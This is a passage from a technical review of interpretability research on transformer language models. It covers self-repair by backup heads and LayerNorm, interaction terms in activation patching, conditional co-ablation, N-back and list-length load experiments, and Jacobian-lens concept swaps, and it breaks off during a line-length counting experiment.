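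Some self-repair comes from LayerNorm rather than from a backup component. Before a transformer computes its logits, LayerNorm divides the residual stream by a number proportional to the stream's overall size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so LayerNorm divides by a smaller number and everything left in the stream has a larger effect on the logits. Rushing and Nanda give a rough estimate that this offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers.

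LayerNorm could by itself make the effect of ablating a head depend on load. When the head is removed, LayerNorm can scale up what remains, which restores more of the correct answer's logit when the remaining logit is larger. Suppose a head adds 0.5 to that logit at every load, and removing it scales up everything else by 2%. If the logit is 15 on an easy item, the model loses 0.5 and regains 2% of the remaining 14.5, or 0.29, for a net loss of 0.21. If the logit is 5 on a hard item, the model loses 0.5 and regains 0.09, for a net loss of 0.41. The ablation effect nearly doubles although the head contributes the same amount. Running the ablated model with the LayerNorm scaling factors from the intact model removes this problem.

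### The interaction inside activation patching

Self-repair is one case of the wider problem that a component's effect depends on what the other components are doing. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) analyses this problem by re-deriving activation patching from causal mediation analysis, a statistical method that divides the effect of a cause into the part that passes through a chosen intermediate step and the part that goes around it. For example, a drug might prevent heart attacks partly by lowering blood pressure and partly in other ways. In a transformer, the cause is a change of prompt and the intermediate step is a component's activation. The residual stream and the other heads in the same layer carry information around the component.

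Let a be a clean prompt, a′ a corrupted version of it, and M the component. Y(a) is the model's score on the clean prompt, and Y(a, M(a′)) is its score on the clean prompt when M has the activation it would have on the corrupted one. Patching can then measure two quantities:

- The natural indirect effect, NIE = Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′)), is the damage from corrupting only this component in a clean run.
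- The pure indirect effect, PIE = Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a′), is the gain from restoring only this component in a corrupted run.

Researchers often treat the first as a measure of what the component itself contributes. But Vaidyanathan and colleagues show that NIE = PIE + INT, where INT is an interaction term:

INT = Y(a) − Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a, M(a′)) + Y(a′)

This is the component's effect when the rest of the model processes the clean prompt, minus its effect when the rest processes the corrupted prompt. Like a load interaction, it is a difference of differences.

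A hypothetical model with two heads, P and Q, illustrates what the term does. The model scores 3 if it finds the right name and 0 if it has no information about the name.

| How the heads combine | Both clean | Only P clean | Only Q clean | Neither clean | NIE of P | PIE of P | INT of P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each adds half | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Either is enough | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | −3 |
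| Both are needed | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | +3 |

If either head is enough, corrupting only P or only Q doesn't change the score. A researcher who tests one head at a time would conclude that neither matters, although the model fails when both are corrupted. If both heads are needed, each gets credit for all 3 points, so their measured importance adds up to twice the score.

The size of INT depends on how far the change of prompt moves the component's activation, how far it moves the activations that bypass the component, and how curved the relation between those activations and the score is. When the two prompts differed by a single word, NIE and PIE ranked the heads of the small model GPT-2 almost identically, with a correlation of 0.996. With less similar prompts on another task, the correlation was as low as 0.15 in a larger version of GPT-2. In a load study, a corrupted prompt that replaces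 every item changes more of the text at high load. INT could then grow with load only because the two prompts are further apart, so it would be safer to replace the same number of items at each load.

### Hidden heads in GPT-2

Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested their analysis on indirect object identification, a task Li and Janson also used, in which the model chooses between two names. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", it should answer "Mary". Wang and colleagues had already identified 26 of GPT-2's 144 heads as the circuit that carries out this task. Three of them, the Name Movers, copy the right name to the output. Eight Backup Name Movers can help when those three are missing, and two Negative Name Movers make the copied name less likely. Most of the rest detect which name appears twice and pass that information on.

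The score was the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one, averaged over 1,000 pairs of prompts. One Name Mover, head 9 in layer 9, had the highest PIE of any head, at 2.575. But its INT was −2.281, so its NIE was only 0.294, which ranked twelfth. This pattern is close to the "either is enough" row of the table.

Ranking heads by PIE instead created the opposite problem, so neither measure is simply the correct one. Nine heads that help detect the repeated name were all in the top 26 by NIE, but eight of them were not in the top 26 by PIE. The corrupted prompts contained no repeated name, so restoring one of these heads by itself gave the later heads little to use.

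A negative INT also does not show which components back each other up, and here only ablating the heads together did. Four of the backup heads behave like Name Movers and have negative INT. If they compensated for the Name Movers, ablating the Name Movers should increase their effect, but three of the four had almost the same effect as before. Another backup head had an INT close to zero, yet its effect grew from 0.05 to 0.31.

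Some heads even switched from raising the score to lowering it once the circuit was ablated. Ablating the 118 heads outside the circuit lowered the score by 1.44 when the circuit was intact but raised it by 1.08 when the circuit was also ablated, so ablating all 144 heads lowered the score by less (3.68) than ablating only the 26 in the circuit (4.75). Ablating extra heads as a control may therefore itself change the score.

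### Finding backups by ablating components together

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, turn joint ablation into a method for finding backups. The researcher supplies a set of primary components, and the method looks for others that become important once that set is gone:

1. Ablate each remaining head by itself and measure how much the output changes.
2. Ablate the primary set, then ablate each remaining head as well, and measure how much further the output changes.
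3. Subtract the first change from the second, and rank the heads by the result.

For a head u and a primary set S, the score is E(u with S removed) − E(u with S present). E is the average squared change in the logits, with more weight on tokens to which the intact model assigns high probability. A head that matters equally in both conditions scores zero, however important it is. Gong and colleagues also prove that, while the primary set is in place, a completely dormant backup can have the same activations, gradients and ablation effect as an irrelevant component.

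On the GPT-2 circuit, ablating the three Name Movers reduced the correct name's lead only from 2.57 to 2.29, because the direct contribution of the eight documented backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Ablating the Name Movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. The method ranked a documented backup above a randomly chosen other head 94.1% of the time, compared with 66.5% for the best of the compared methods that use only the intact model and 50% for guessing.

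Two controls make this result more convincing. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the Name Movers in depth, damage to the task and total change in output. Removing these sets instead of the Name Movers gave a figure of 40%, so general damage does not reveal the backups. In the second control, they ablated the Name Movers and then froze the method's top eight heads at their outputs from the intact model, so those heads could not respond. The lead fell by a further 0.90, compared with 0.27 when they froze eight random heads, although the random figure varied widely.

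The evidence from other settings is weaker. In 12 further tests covering four kinds of head, the ranking agreed with repair measured by freezing in 11 of them, but the average agreement was only 0.12, where 1 means identical rankings. Gong and colleagues also tried eight other models from six architecture families, using heads that continue repeated sequences. Adding the method's chosen heads to an incomplete circuit worked better than adding random heads in all eight models, but better than adding the model's next-strongest heads of the same kind in only five.

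The method's results also partly disagree with those of Vaidyanathan and colleagues, who found that some documented backups do not matter more when the Name Movers are missing. One paper measures changes to the whole output, while the other measures only the gap between two names. A load study should probably select backups using the same score it uses to report its results.

### Interactions between groups of heads

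In *Mechanistic Tomography*, Erramilli (2026) measured how the three groups of name-handling heads interact. The interaction between two groups is the damage from ablating both minus the sum of the damage from ablating each alone. On one prompt template, ablating the Name Movers lowered the right name's lead by 0.463, and ablating the backups lowered it by 0.350. Ablating both lowered it by 1.869, compared with a sum of 0.813, so the interaction was about 1.06.

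Erramilli repeated the measurement over eight prompt formats, replacing the heads' outputs either with their averages or with zeros:

| Groups ablated together | Interaction, mean ablation | Interaction, zero ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Name Movers and Backup Name Movers | 1.08 | 1.27 |
| Name Movers and Negative Name Movers | 1.83 | 1.68 |
| Backup and Negative Name Movers | 0.50 | 0.52 |

The order is the same with mean and zero ablation, and the largest interaction does not involve the backups. With mean ablation, removing the Negative Name Movers alone raised the lead by 2.27. Removing them together with the Name Movers raised it by only 0.14, because without the Name Movers there was much less of the right name left to suppress. The results for zero ablation imply that removing the Name Movers alone raised the lead by about 0.12, so that test would make the heads that write the correct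 answer look mildly harmful.

An experiment's ability to detect backups also depends on how many heads it removes. Erramilli tried to predict the effect of ablating various subsets of these heads. Accounting for the interaction between Name Movers and backups reduced the average error only from 0.386 to 0.377, while accounting for the interaction between Name Movers and Negative Name Movers reduced it to 0.259. The backups matter most when the whole primary route is removed, and most of the subsets left some of it in place.

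Nearly all of this evidence comes from one task in one small model from 2019. *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (Khemais, 2026) looked for interactions on the same task in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a newer and larger model, by editing component weights instead of activations. It found a nonzero interaction in three of the five cases tested.

### When backups run out under load

Suppose a component adds 2 to the correct answer's logit difference at every load. At low load its backups can replace all of this, but at high load they can replace only 0.5, perhaps because they are already handling other items. These invented scores show the result:

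| | Low load | High load |
|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| Component ablated | 4.0 | 1.5 |
| Backups ablated | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| Both ablated | 2.0 | 1.0 |

An ordinary ablation study would report the first two rows, where the component has an effect of 0 at low load and 1.5 at high load. The model appears to use the component only at high load. In the last two rows, the backups are removed and the component's effect is 2 at both loads, so the load interaction disappears.

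If the model really did recruit the component only at high load, and these backups played no part, the bottom row would read 4.0 and 1.5. The interaction would be 1.5 with or without the backups. Separating the two explanations therefore takes all four conditions at every load, and a comparison of two load interactions:

- with backups present: [Y(intact) − Y(component ablated)] at high load, minus the same difference at low load;
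- with backups ablated: [Y(backups ablated) − Y(both ablated)] at high load, minus the same difference at low load.

If the second is close to zero while the first is large, the backups were compensating less at high load. If the two are equal, these backups do not explain the effect. The design can also reveal an interaction that ordinary ablation misses. If the model relies on a component more at high load but the backups also compensate more, the two changes can cancel out.

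The experiment is harder to run than the table suggests because different components may act as backups at different loads. Researchers would have to search for backups at each load, then ablate the full set at every load. They should search on one set of items and test on another. Otherwise, they might select heads that happened to matter on the low-load items, which would inflate the low-load effect and make the interaction seem to disappear. They would also need to repeat the test with matched sets of heads that are not backups, as Gong and colleagues did with the primary set.

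Removing the backups does not remove every source of self-repair. LayerNorm would still rescale the residual stream, and components like the Negative Name Movers would still suppress less when there was less to suppress. An interaction that remains after removing the known backups could come from either of these effects, or from backups that nobody has found.

Ablating the backup heads also removes anything they contribute in the intact model, which could push scores at high load to the floor. Freezing them at their outputs from the intact model avoids this, because it blocks only their response to the component's ablation. But freezing also hides any part of the component's normal influence that passes through them.

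None of these studies tested whether a component matters more when the task gets harder. Gong and colleagues came closest when they removed progressively more of the Name Movers and found that the backups' response grew. But this varied the amount of damage rather than the load, since every prompt in the task has just two names to choose between. Researchers could vary the load by using longer lists, like the ones Gur-Arieh and colleagues used to test how models retrieve paired items, but they would first have to identify the primary and backup heads for that task.

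## Experiments that vary how much must be held in memory

The most direct test for a load interaction keeps the task the same and changes only the number of items. Researchers have done this with the N-back task, lists of paired items and words of different lengths. They mostly wanted to know how a model remembers, not whether one component matters more under load, but they measured the effects of interventions at several loads.

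### The N-back task in fifteen models

In the N-back task, the model reports whether each letter matches the one N places back. Gong used sequences of 24 letters drawn from 20 consonants. The prompt gives a one-sentence instruction and three solved sequences, then the test sequence, with one letter and its answer on each line. It always shows the correct answers for earlier letters, so one mistake can't cause another.

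At each letter, Gong compared the log-probabilities of "match" and "no match", and counted the model as answering "match" if the difference exceeded a threshold. The threshold came from 200 calibration sequences, and the scores from 1,000 other sequences for each model and each N. Sensitivity is

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of matches that the model reports, and the false-alarm rate is the share of non-matches that it reports as matches. The function z converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve. A model with a hit rate of 81% and a false-alarm rate of 23% has a d′ of 0.88 + 0.74 = 1.62.

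The 15 models come from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 families and have between 70 million and 14 billion parameters, which is small by the standards of 2026. Their d′ fell as N rose, and it increased with model size much more on the easy version. Qwen2.5-14B, the largest model, scored 4.28 at N = 1 and 1.15 at N = 6. Presenting the letters one at a time in a chat produced a similar decline in four Qwen models.

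Gong used activation patching to find the heads that do the task. The sequences in each pair differed only in the target, the letter N places back, so they had different right answers. One head usually dominated, and it was the same head at every N. At N = 2, patching that head alone restored 16% to 73% of the difference between the two runs, depending on the model.

### Finding the right letter and misreading it

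A transformer keeps the whole sequence in its context and can attend to any earlier letter, so forgetting cannot explain the decline. Attention may instead be too imprecise. A head's attention weights add up to one, so any weight on the target's neighbours leaves less for the target. Gong and Zhang (2024), in *Self-Attention Limits Working Memory Capacity of Transformer-Based Models*, trained 50 very small transformers for each N and found that accuracy fell logarithmically as N rose, which they linked to the spread of attention.

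The other explanation is that the model finds the right letter, but information about other letters interferes with its decision. Xiong, Ji-An and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like Working Memory Interference in Large Language Models*, found that models store several remembered items in overlapping representations, so recalling one depends on suppressing the others. Suppressing information about the items' content improved performance. Models also erred towards recent items, as people do.

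Gong points out that imprecise attention would also produce errors towards neighbouring items, and tests the two explanations on the trials that models got wrong. If imprecise attention caused the errors, it should miss the target when the model fails to report a match. But the important heads attended to a neighbour more than to the target in only 16% of these misses at N = 2, 7% at N = 3 and 8% at N = 4. In most of the other misses, either the heads' output already pointed to the wrong answer, or it pointed to the right answer but later layers did not preserve it.

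False alarms on lures look different, because the heads search for the current letter and find it at the lure. Avoiding the error requires information about how far back that letter was, which a linear probe could read from the residual stream almost perfectly. In the median model, the probe scored a random match higher than a random lure 100% of the time at N = 2 and 98% at N = 3. The model's own preference for "match" was higher on the match only 63% and 58% of the time. This suggests that the model mostly doesn't use the information.

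### The effect of each intervention at each load

Gong then intervened on all 15 models at N = 2, 3 and 4. Two combinations of model and N had an intact d′ below 0.3, so the overall figures cover the remaining 43:

- Replacing the outputs of the ten most important heads with their averages lowered d′ by a median of 0.93, while doing the same to ten random heads from the same layers changed it by 0.00.
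- Sharpening the attention of the top three heads raised d′ by 0.05.
- Removing half of the letter content of every earlier item except the target raised it by 0.60.

For the last intervention, Gong averaged the activations for each of the 20 letters. The differences between these averages span a 19-dimensional subspace that encodes letter identity. At every layer, the intervention halves each distracting letter's component in this subspace, which weakens the encoding of the letter's identity but leaves its position intact. Halving the components in a random subspace of the same size lowered d′ by 0.03. Removing the target's letter lowered d′ by a median of 1.54 in the cases tested.

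The results can also show whether any of these effects depends on load. Thirteen models have usable scores at all three loads, and their medians are:

| | N = 2 | N = 3 | N = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact d′ | 2.06 | 1.42 | 0.94 |
| Change after ablating the top ten heads | −1.36 | −0.93 | −0.66 |
| Loss as a share of intact d′ | 72% | 68% | 67% |
| Change after ablating ten random heads | −0.03 | −0.02 | +0.02 |
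| Change after sharpening attention | +0.02 | +0.01 | +0.06 |
| Change after removing distractor content | +0.61 | +0.71 | +0.44 |

Ablating the important heads lowers d′ by less as the load rises. The load interaction from N = 2 to N = 4 is negative in 12 of the 13 models, with a median of −0.53. However, d′ is 0 at chance, so a model that scores 0.94 at N = 4 cannot lose the 1.36 that the median model loses at N = 2 without falling below chance. The loss barely changes as a share of the intact score.

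Neither version of the result suggests that these heads matter more under load. The floor is less of a concern for Qwen2.5-14B, whose intact scores of 2.42, 1.60 and 1.29 at the three loads fell by 0.48, 0.17 and 0.21. But the ablation did little damage to this model at any load, and backup heads could be compensating for some of the loss. Across all 15 models, ablating the top ten heads hurt larger models less, which suggests that larger models spread the task over more heads.

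In the median model, ablating random heads hurt performance no more at N = 4 than at N = 2, which is evidence against the explanation that hard items are simply more fragile. The exception is the smallest model, Pythia-70m, where ablating ten random heads lowered d′ by 1.08 at N = 2 and 1.28 at N = 3. Ten heads are a poor control in that model because they are about a fifth of its 48 heads.

### Comparing gains at different loads

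Removing distractor content raises d′, so a floor does not limit its effect, but the gains do not grow steadily with N either. In Qwen2.5-14B they were 0.46, 1.78 and 0.76 at N = 2, 3 and 4. Comparing only N = 2 and N = 3 would suggest that interference matters far more at the higher load, while comparing only N = 3 and N = 4 would suggest the opposite.

Gong explains why the intervention works with a linear model of the decision:

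d′(α) = [S + (1 − α)β] / √[(1 − α)²σ_D² + σ_z²]

Here α is the share of distractor content removed, and S is the distance between matches and non-matches that comes from the target alone. Distractors shift that distance by β, which is negative when lures make non-matches look like matches, and add variance σ_D². All other noise has variance σ_z². Removing distractor content reduces both the shift and the added variance, whichever head wrote it. Sharpening one head removes only the distractor content that comes through that head, which is little if the head already attends mostly to the target.

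The false alarms fit this account. In the 14 models that Gong examined at N = 2 and 3, removing half the distractor content reduced the median false-alarm rate from 23% to 9%, while the hit rate hardly changed (81% before and 83% after). But the formula does not explain why removing all of the content helped less, raising d′ by a median of only 0.46.

In the formula, the gain also depends on the signal strength S, so a larger gain does not mean that there was more interference to remove. Suppose β is 0, the distractors' variance is 3 and the other noise has variance 1. Removing half the distractor content then raises d′ from 2.0 to 3.0 if S = 4, but from 1.0 to 1.5 if S = 2. The gain is twice as large with the stronger signal, although the interference is the same. Dividing each gain by the model's intact score corrects for this. After this correction, the median gain in the 13 models is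 30% at N = 2, 55% at N = 3 and 44% at N = 4, which still does not rise steadily.

Gong agrees with Xiong and colleagues that interference limits these models, but their interventions differ in strength and in which models they help. Gong repeated the earlier intervention, which removes a single direction at the positions where the model answers, and found a median gain of 0.11, about a fifth as large. Xiong and colleagues found the largest gains in the weakest models, whereas Gong's gains grew with model size. Both interventions make the task easier rather than disabling part of the model, so neither shows that a component matters more at high load.

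### What N demands of a transformer

Small transformers trained only on N-back raise a more basic doubt about whether a higher N requires a transformer to hold more in memory. The simplest one Gong trained has a single attention layer and no residual stream. Its d′ fell from 2.67 at N = 1 to 2.15 at N = 6.

This model outputs a weighted average of the letters it attends to, and an average with fixed weights is not enough to tell whether two letters are equal. Suppose each letter adds some amount to a "match" score. A target of t must then raise the score more than a target of k when the current letter is t, and less when the current letter is k. With fixed weights this is impossible, because each target adds the same amount whatever the current letter is. So the model can only detect a match by attending differently when the letters match.

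When Gong forced the trained models to divide their attention between the current letter and the target in fixed proportions, d′ fell to about zero, even though attention was on exactly the right letters. At N = 1, every model gave the target more attention when it matched. Only 48% did at N = 4 and 18% at N = 6, while the rest gave it less. Training at a higher load therefore tended to produce a different strategy. But Gong trained separate models for each N, so no single model switched strategy as its load increased.

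Adding a second layer removes the problem, because the first layer can copy the letter from N places earlier into the current position and the second can compare the two letters. With learned position codes, which mark where each letter stands, two-layer models scored between 6.4 and 7.2 at every N. One model trained on all six values of N scored between 7.7 and 7.8. Xiong and colleagues also found that a two-layer transformer can learn to solve the task perfectly.

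A two-layer transformer needs the same two steps for 6-back as for 1-back. Pretrained models do worse at high N because of how they learned to do the task, not because the task needs more storage. N is therefore an awkward measure of load for a transformer, though it is a natural one for a person, who has to keep the last N letters in mind.

It is a better measure for some recurrent networks, which read one item at a time and compress everything they have read into a state of fixed size. Gong trained an LSTM, one such network, on the same task. With a state of 32 numbers, its d′ fell from 8.2 to 1.8 as N rose, but with 512 numbers it solved the task at every N. State size explains only part of the drop, because the d′ of a selective state-space model fell from 8.2 to 2.9 even with 512 numbers.

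For a transformer, a more suitable measure of memory load might be the number of items that compete with the right one. *Unable to Forget* (2025) varied this kind of interference in models from 0.6 billion to over 600 billion parameters. Retrieval accuracy fell steadily with the logarithm of the interference, with no sign of levelling off. The paper describes this limit as independent of input length. *Backward Digit Span Benchmarks Working Memory in LLMs* points out that a model that keeps every input in its context can still confuse the items when it has to manipulate them, which is a general reason to expect such limits. Both papers study performance, so neither identifies a component that matters more as the competition grows.

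### Longer lists change how models find an answer

Adding pairs to a list gives a transformer more to distinguish. A list of 20 people and their favourite foods contains 20 possible answers, and the model has to keep track of which food belongs to whom. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe three retrieval mechanisms. The positional mechanism uses the position of the clause, the lexical mechanism uses the word in the question, and the reflexive mechanism uses a direct pointer to the answer.

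The reflexive mechanism makes sense because a token cannot attend to later tokens. In "Ann loves pie", the model processes "Ann" before it reaches "pie", so the vector at "Ann" cannot contain information about the food. To answer "Who loves pie?", the model can store a pointer to "Ann" at "pie", find "pie" when it appears in the question, and follow the pointer back to "Ann".

All three mechanisms normally lead to the same answer. To tell them apart, Gur-Arieh and colleagues built pairs of prompts in which they lead to different ones:

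| | First prompt | Second prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Clause 1 | Ann loves ale | Joe loves ale |
| Clause 2 | Joe loves jam | Ann loves pie |
| Clause 3 | Pete loves pie | Pete loves jam |
| Clause 4 | Tim loves tea | Tim loves tea |
| Question | What does Tim love? | What does Ann love? |

They ran the second prompt and copied the residual stream at its last token into a run of the first, at a layer just before the model retrieves its answer. The copied vector contains whatever the model would have used to find Ann's food. If it encodes "second clause", the model answers "jam". If it encodes "Ann", the model answers "ale", and if it encodes a pointer to "pie", the model answers "pie". If the copied vector has no effect, the answer is still "tea".

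"Pie" was also the right answer to the second prompt, so the vector might have contained the answer rather than a pointer to it. To check, Gur-Arieh and colleagues changed that answer to "cod", a word that doesn't appear in the first prompt. Copying the vector at the same layer did not make the model say "cod", but copying it one layer later did. At the earlier layer, the vector held a pointer that matched nothing in the first prompt.

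With 20 groups, the positional mechanism weakened in the middle of the list because its signal became blurred, and models often named an item from a nearby clause. Gur-Arieh and colleagues summarized the mixture of mechanisms in a formula for the score of the item in group i:

Y(i) = w_pos · N(i; P, σ²) + w_lex · [i = L] + w_ref · [i = R]

P, L and R are the groups that the three mechanisms point to. The first term is a bell curve centred on P, and its width σ depends on where P is in the list. The brackets in the other two terms equal 1 when i is L or R, respectively, and 0 otherwise, and the weights of these terms also vary with position. When fitted to the answers of gemma-2-2b-it on one task, the formula matched the model's probabilities with an average similarity of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match. A purely positional account scored 0.44, and giving every item the same probability scored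 0.50.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues then ran the experiment at every list length from 3 to 20 in two models. As the list grew, the positional mechanism remained reliable for the first and last groups but lost influence in the middle. Probes also became less accurate at distinguishing the positions of middle groups.

Examining each part of the list separately matters because an average over the whole list would change with length even if the results for each part did not. If the positional mechanism determined 95% of answers at the ends and 50% in the middle at every length, the average would fall from 80% for a list of 3, which has one middle group, to 54.5% for a list of 20, which has eighteen. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found a decline within the middle, which the growing share of middle groups cannot explain.

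However, Gur-Arieh and colleagues measured the shares of the three mechanisms by making them point to different answers. When the experimenters instead made the positional mechanism point to the same answer as one of the others, the model consistently gave that answer. A mechanism that doesn't determine the answer in most conflicts might still contribute to ordinary answers, where all three mechanisms point to the same one.

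This also affects what an ablation would find. Suppose a head carries the lexical signal with the same strength at every list length. In a short list, the positional signal is precise enough for the model to find the answer without that head. The positional signal is too imprecise for this in the middle of a long list, so ablating the head would do more damage there, even though the head does the same work. Gur-Arieh and colleagues did not test individual heads in this way.

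Changing the question can change which connections matter, even when the load stays the same. When the question asked for the first item in a group, preventing the query word from attending to its earlier mention and the token after that mention reduced accuracy to 6%. When the question asked for the second item, accuracy was still 90% after blocking the query word's attention to every listed item. Load experiments on such lists therefore need to use questions about the same kind of item at every list length.

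### A length effect without a memory limit

Like a longer list, a longer word to repeat gives a model more to hold in memory. Psychologists treat a length effect, meaning more errors on longer words, as a sign of a working-memory store with limited capacity. In *A Neural Model for Word Repetition*, Dager, Sobczyk and colleagues (2025) looked for this effect in a small LSTM with 128 units per layer. The LSTM, which is not a language model, receives a word as a sequence of speech sounds and then has to produce the same sounds in order.

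The researchers trained the model on the 30,000 most frequent English words and tested it on 1,200 items, half of them short and half long. It correctly repeated every real word and 97.25% of the invented words. Errors on invented words rose slightly with length (correlation 0.220).

They then set the output of one unit at a time to zero. Most of the damaged networks got fewer than 20% of the items wrong, but without unit 49 the error rate reached about 80% for both real and invented words. The correlation between length and errors was now 0.665. These results alone do not show that unit 49 helps the network remember long words.

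But when Dager and colleagues examined the errors, they found that the damaged network stopped producing sounds too early. A network that always stopped after five sounds would repeat every word of up to five sounds and fail on every longer one, even if it had stored all the sounds perfectly. The intact network, like people, made fewer errors at the end of a word than in the middle. Early stopping also explains why this advantage disappeared without unit 49.

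The two correlations also can't be compared as measures of damage, because the intact network made so few errors that length could not correlate strongly with them. Researchers could test memory separately from stopping by making the damaged network continue to the word's full length and scoring each sound individually. If it then produced the missing sounds correctly, unit 49 would matter for stopping at the right point, not for remembering the word.

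### Longer inputs give an ablation more to remove

Input length can also confound the results when researchers ablate a component at every token position. If each pair in a list takes up five tokens, the ablation replaces the component's output at 20 positions for 4 pairs and at 100 positions for 20 pairs. Each replacement can introduce an error that carries into later layers, so the total damage may increase with the length of the list even if the model relies on the component no more for long lists than for short ones.

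Gong's sequences are equally long at every N, but the distance to the target grows with N. Each letter is followed by its answer and a line break, so the target is three tokens back at N = 1 and 18 tokens back at N = 6. If a component helps the model look further back, ablating it could hurt performance more at higher N for reasons unrelated to how much the model must remember.

For lists, where the length of the text has to grow, a researcher can run two comparisons. One is to ablate the component only at the query position, the last token of the question, where the model assembles its answer. The number of altered positions is then one at every load. The other is to add irrelevant text to the short lists until they are as long as the longest. These invented figures show the damage, in log-odds, from ablating one component:

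| | 4 pairs, 20 tokens | 4 pairs with filler, 100 tokens | 20 pairs, 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablated at every position | 0.4 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Ablated at the query position only | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

Comparing the first and last figures in the top row, as an ordinary experiment would, gives a load interaction of 0.9. But adding filler to the short list increases the damage by 0.8 without adding any pairs, so only 0.1 of the interaction can be attributed to the number of pairs. Ablating only at the query position also gives an interaction of 0.1.

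Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that the vectors at the listed items contain the information that links each item to its partner. A component that writes this information does so while the model reads the list, so ablating it only at the query position would show no effect at any load. To include such components, a researcher could ablate at both the query position and the tokens of the one pair that the question asks about. This still alters about the same number of positions at every load.

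Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested whether the change of mechanism came from the number of groups or the length of the text. They added sentences such as "this is a known fact" to lists of 3 to 19 groups until each was as long as a list of 20. Results for the padded lists closely resembled those for unpadded lists with the same number of groups, so the number of groups, rather than the length of the text, explained most of the change.

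However, enough filler can change how a model does the task. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues added much more of it, up to 500 tokens between consecutive groups, the lexical mechanism weakened, and the positional mechanism gained some influence but became less precise. Placing the filler between the pairs, where the extra pairs would be, at least keeps the distance from the question to the answer similar in the short and long lists. The filler also has to be free of names and foods, which would give the model more items to confuse.

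## Experiments that keep the text fixed and change what is asked

Adding filler makes a short list as long as a long one, but the two texts still differ. A stricter design gives the model the same text every time and changes only the question. For example, a researcher can give a model a Spanish passage and ask it either to continue the passage or to name the language. Both tasks depend on the language, but in different ways.

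Asking different questions about the same passage removes several confounds, because the words, the length and the number of items that could compete with the right one all stay the same. If the question comes after the passage, the activations throughout the passage are also identical, since tokens cannot attend to later ones. Any difference must then arise at the question or after it.

The questions still differ, and the answers may differ in format and in the kind of work they require. For example, continuing a passage and naming its language are different tasks rather than different amounts of the same task. These experiments therefore vary demand in a looser sense than load. They change whether a task requires a piece of information and what the model has to do with it.

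### The Jacobian lens and the J-space

Anthropic's experiments of July 2026 rely on the Jacobian lens, a method for finding out which words an activation disposes the model to say. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* builds it in three steps:

1. Take a prompt, a layer ℓ and a token position t. Compute how a tiny change to the residual stream there would change the residual stream at the last layer, both at t and at every later position t′. The result is a matrix of derivatives, called a Jacobian.
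2. Average these matrices over all positions and 1,000 prompts. This gives one matrix per layer, J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t].
3. To read an activation h, multiply it by J_ℓ and then apply the model's own output step: lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h)). Here W_U is the matrix that turns the final residual stream into one logit per vocabulary token.

The result is a ranked list of tokens. If "Spanish" is near the top, the activation tends, on average over many contexts, to make the model output "Spanish" now or later. Each row of W_U J_ℓ is the direction for one token, called its J-lens vector.

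The J-space is the set of points that a few of these vectors can produce when added together with positive weights:

h_J = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + a_k v_k, with every a ≥ 0 and k usually at most 25.

An activation's J-space component is the point in J-space nearest to that activation. It accounts for at most 10% of the variance in activations and has meaningful content only in layers about 38% to 92% of the way through the model.

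The lens averages a direction's effects across contexts and later positions, and this determines which directions it can find. In *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) show that how strongly the lens picks up a direction is the product of three quantities: the average size of the direction's effect on the output, how steady that effect is across later positions, and how steady it is across contexts. Suppose a push along one direction raises the logit of "Spanish" by 2 in every context, while a push along another raises it by 6 in half of all contexts and lowers it by 6 in the rest. The averages are 2 and 0, so the lens finds only the first direction. Information that the model uses differently in different contexts can therefore matter even if it is missing from the J-space. They also prove that the share of variance a direction explains gives no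 information about how strongly the lens selects it.

To test whether the model uses what the lens finds, Anthropic's researchers swap two concepts. They write the activation's content along the two J-lens vectors as a pair of coordinates, c, exchange the coordinates, and put the result back:

h_new = h + V(swap(c) − c)

V is the matrix whose columns are the two vectors. If an activation contains 3 units of "Spanish" and 0.5 of "French", it contains 0.5 units of "Spanish" and 3 of "French" afterwards. The part of the activation at right angles to both vectors stays the same.

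### A passage whose language nobody names

The first of two targeted experiments used eight short passages that never mention their own language. The model, Claude Sonnet 4.5 by default, had four kinds of task: naming the language, answering a question that depends on it, continuing the passage, and detecting whether the passage switches language partway. The researchers swapped the language with another one at the tokens of the question. One Spanish passage gave these results:

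| Task | Untouched model | "Spanish" and "French" swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in the language | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Detect an inserted French sentence | Yes | Yes |

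Over the eight passages, the answers to the first two kinds of task followed the swap on essentially every trial, while continuation and detection hardly changed. The name of the language appeared in the lens about equally often in all four conditions, so the swap had about as much to exchange in the tasks it barely affected as in those it changed.

The changed author and currency are better evidence than the changed language name. Researchers build the J-lens vector for "French" to promote that word, so adding it predictably makes the model say "French". The model can answer "Victor Hugo" only if later layers use the swapped concept to look up an author.

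The unchanged continuations are harder to interpret. The swap affected only the question's tokens, so the model could still attend to the untouched Spanish passage and continue it. The result shows that continuing the text does not depend on the language label at the question's tokens. A continuation that stayed in Spanish also would not reveal a small rise in the probability of French words.

### Counting the characters in a line

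In the second experiment, the model read passages with line breaks at a regular width. To continue such a passage properly, it has to track how many characters a line contains. The researchers compared three tasks on 11 passages: continuing the text with line breaks in the right places, stating the length of a line, and giving the first letter of that number written as a word.

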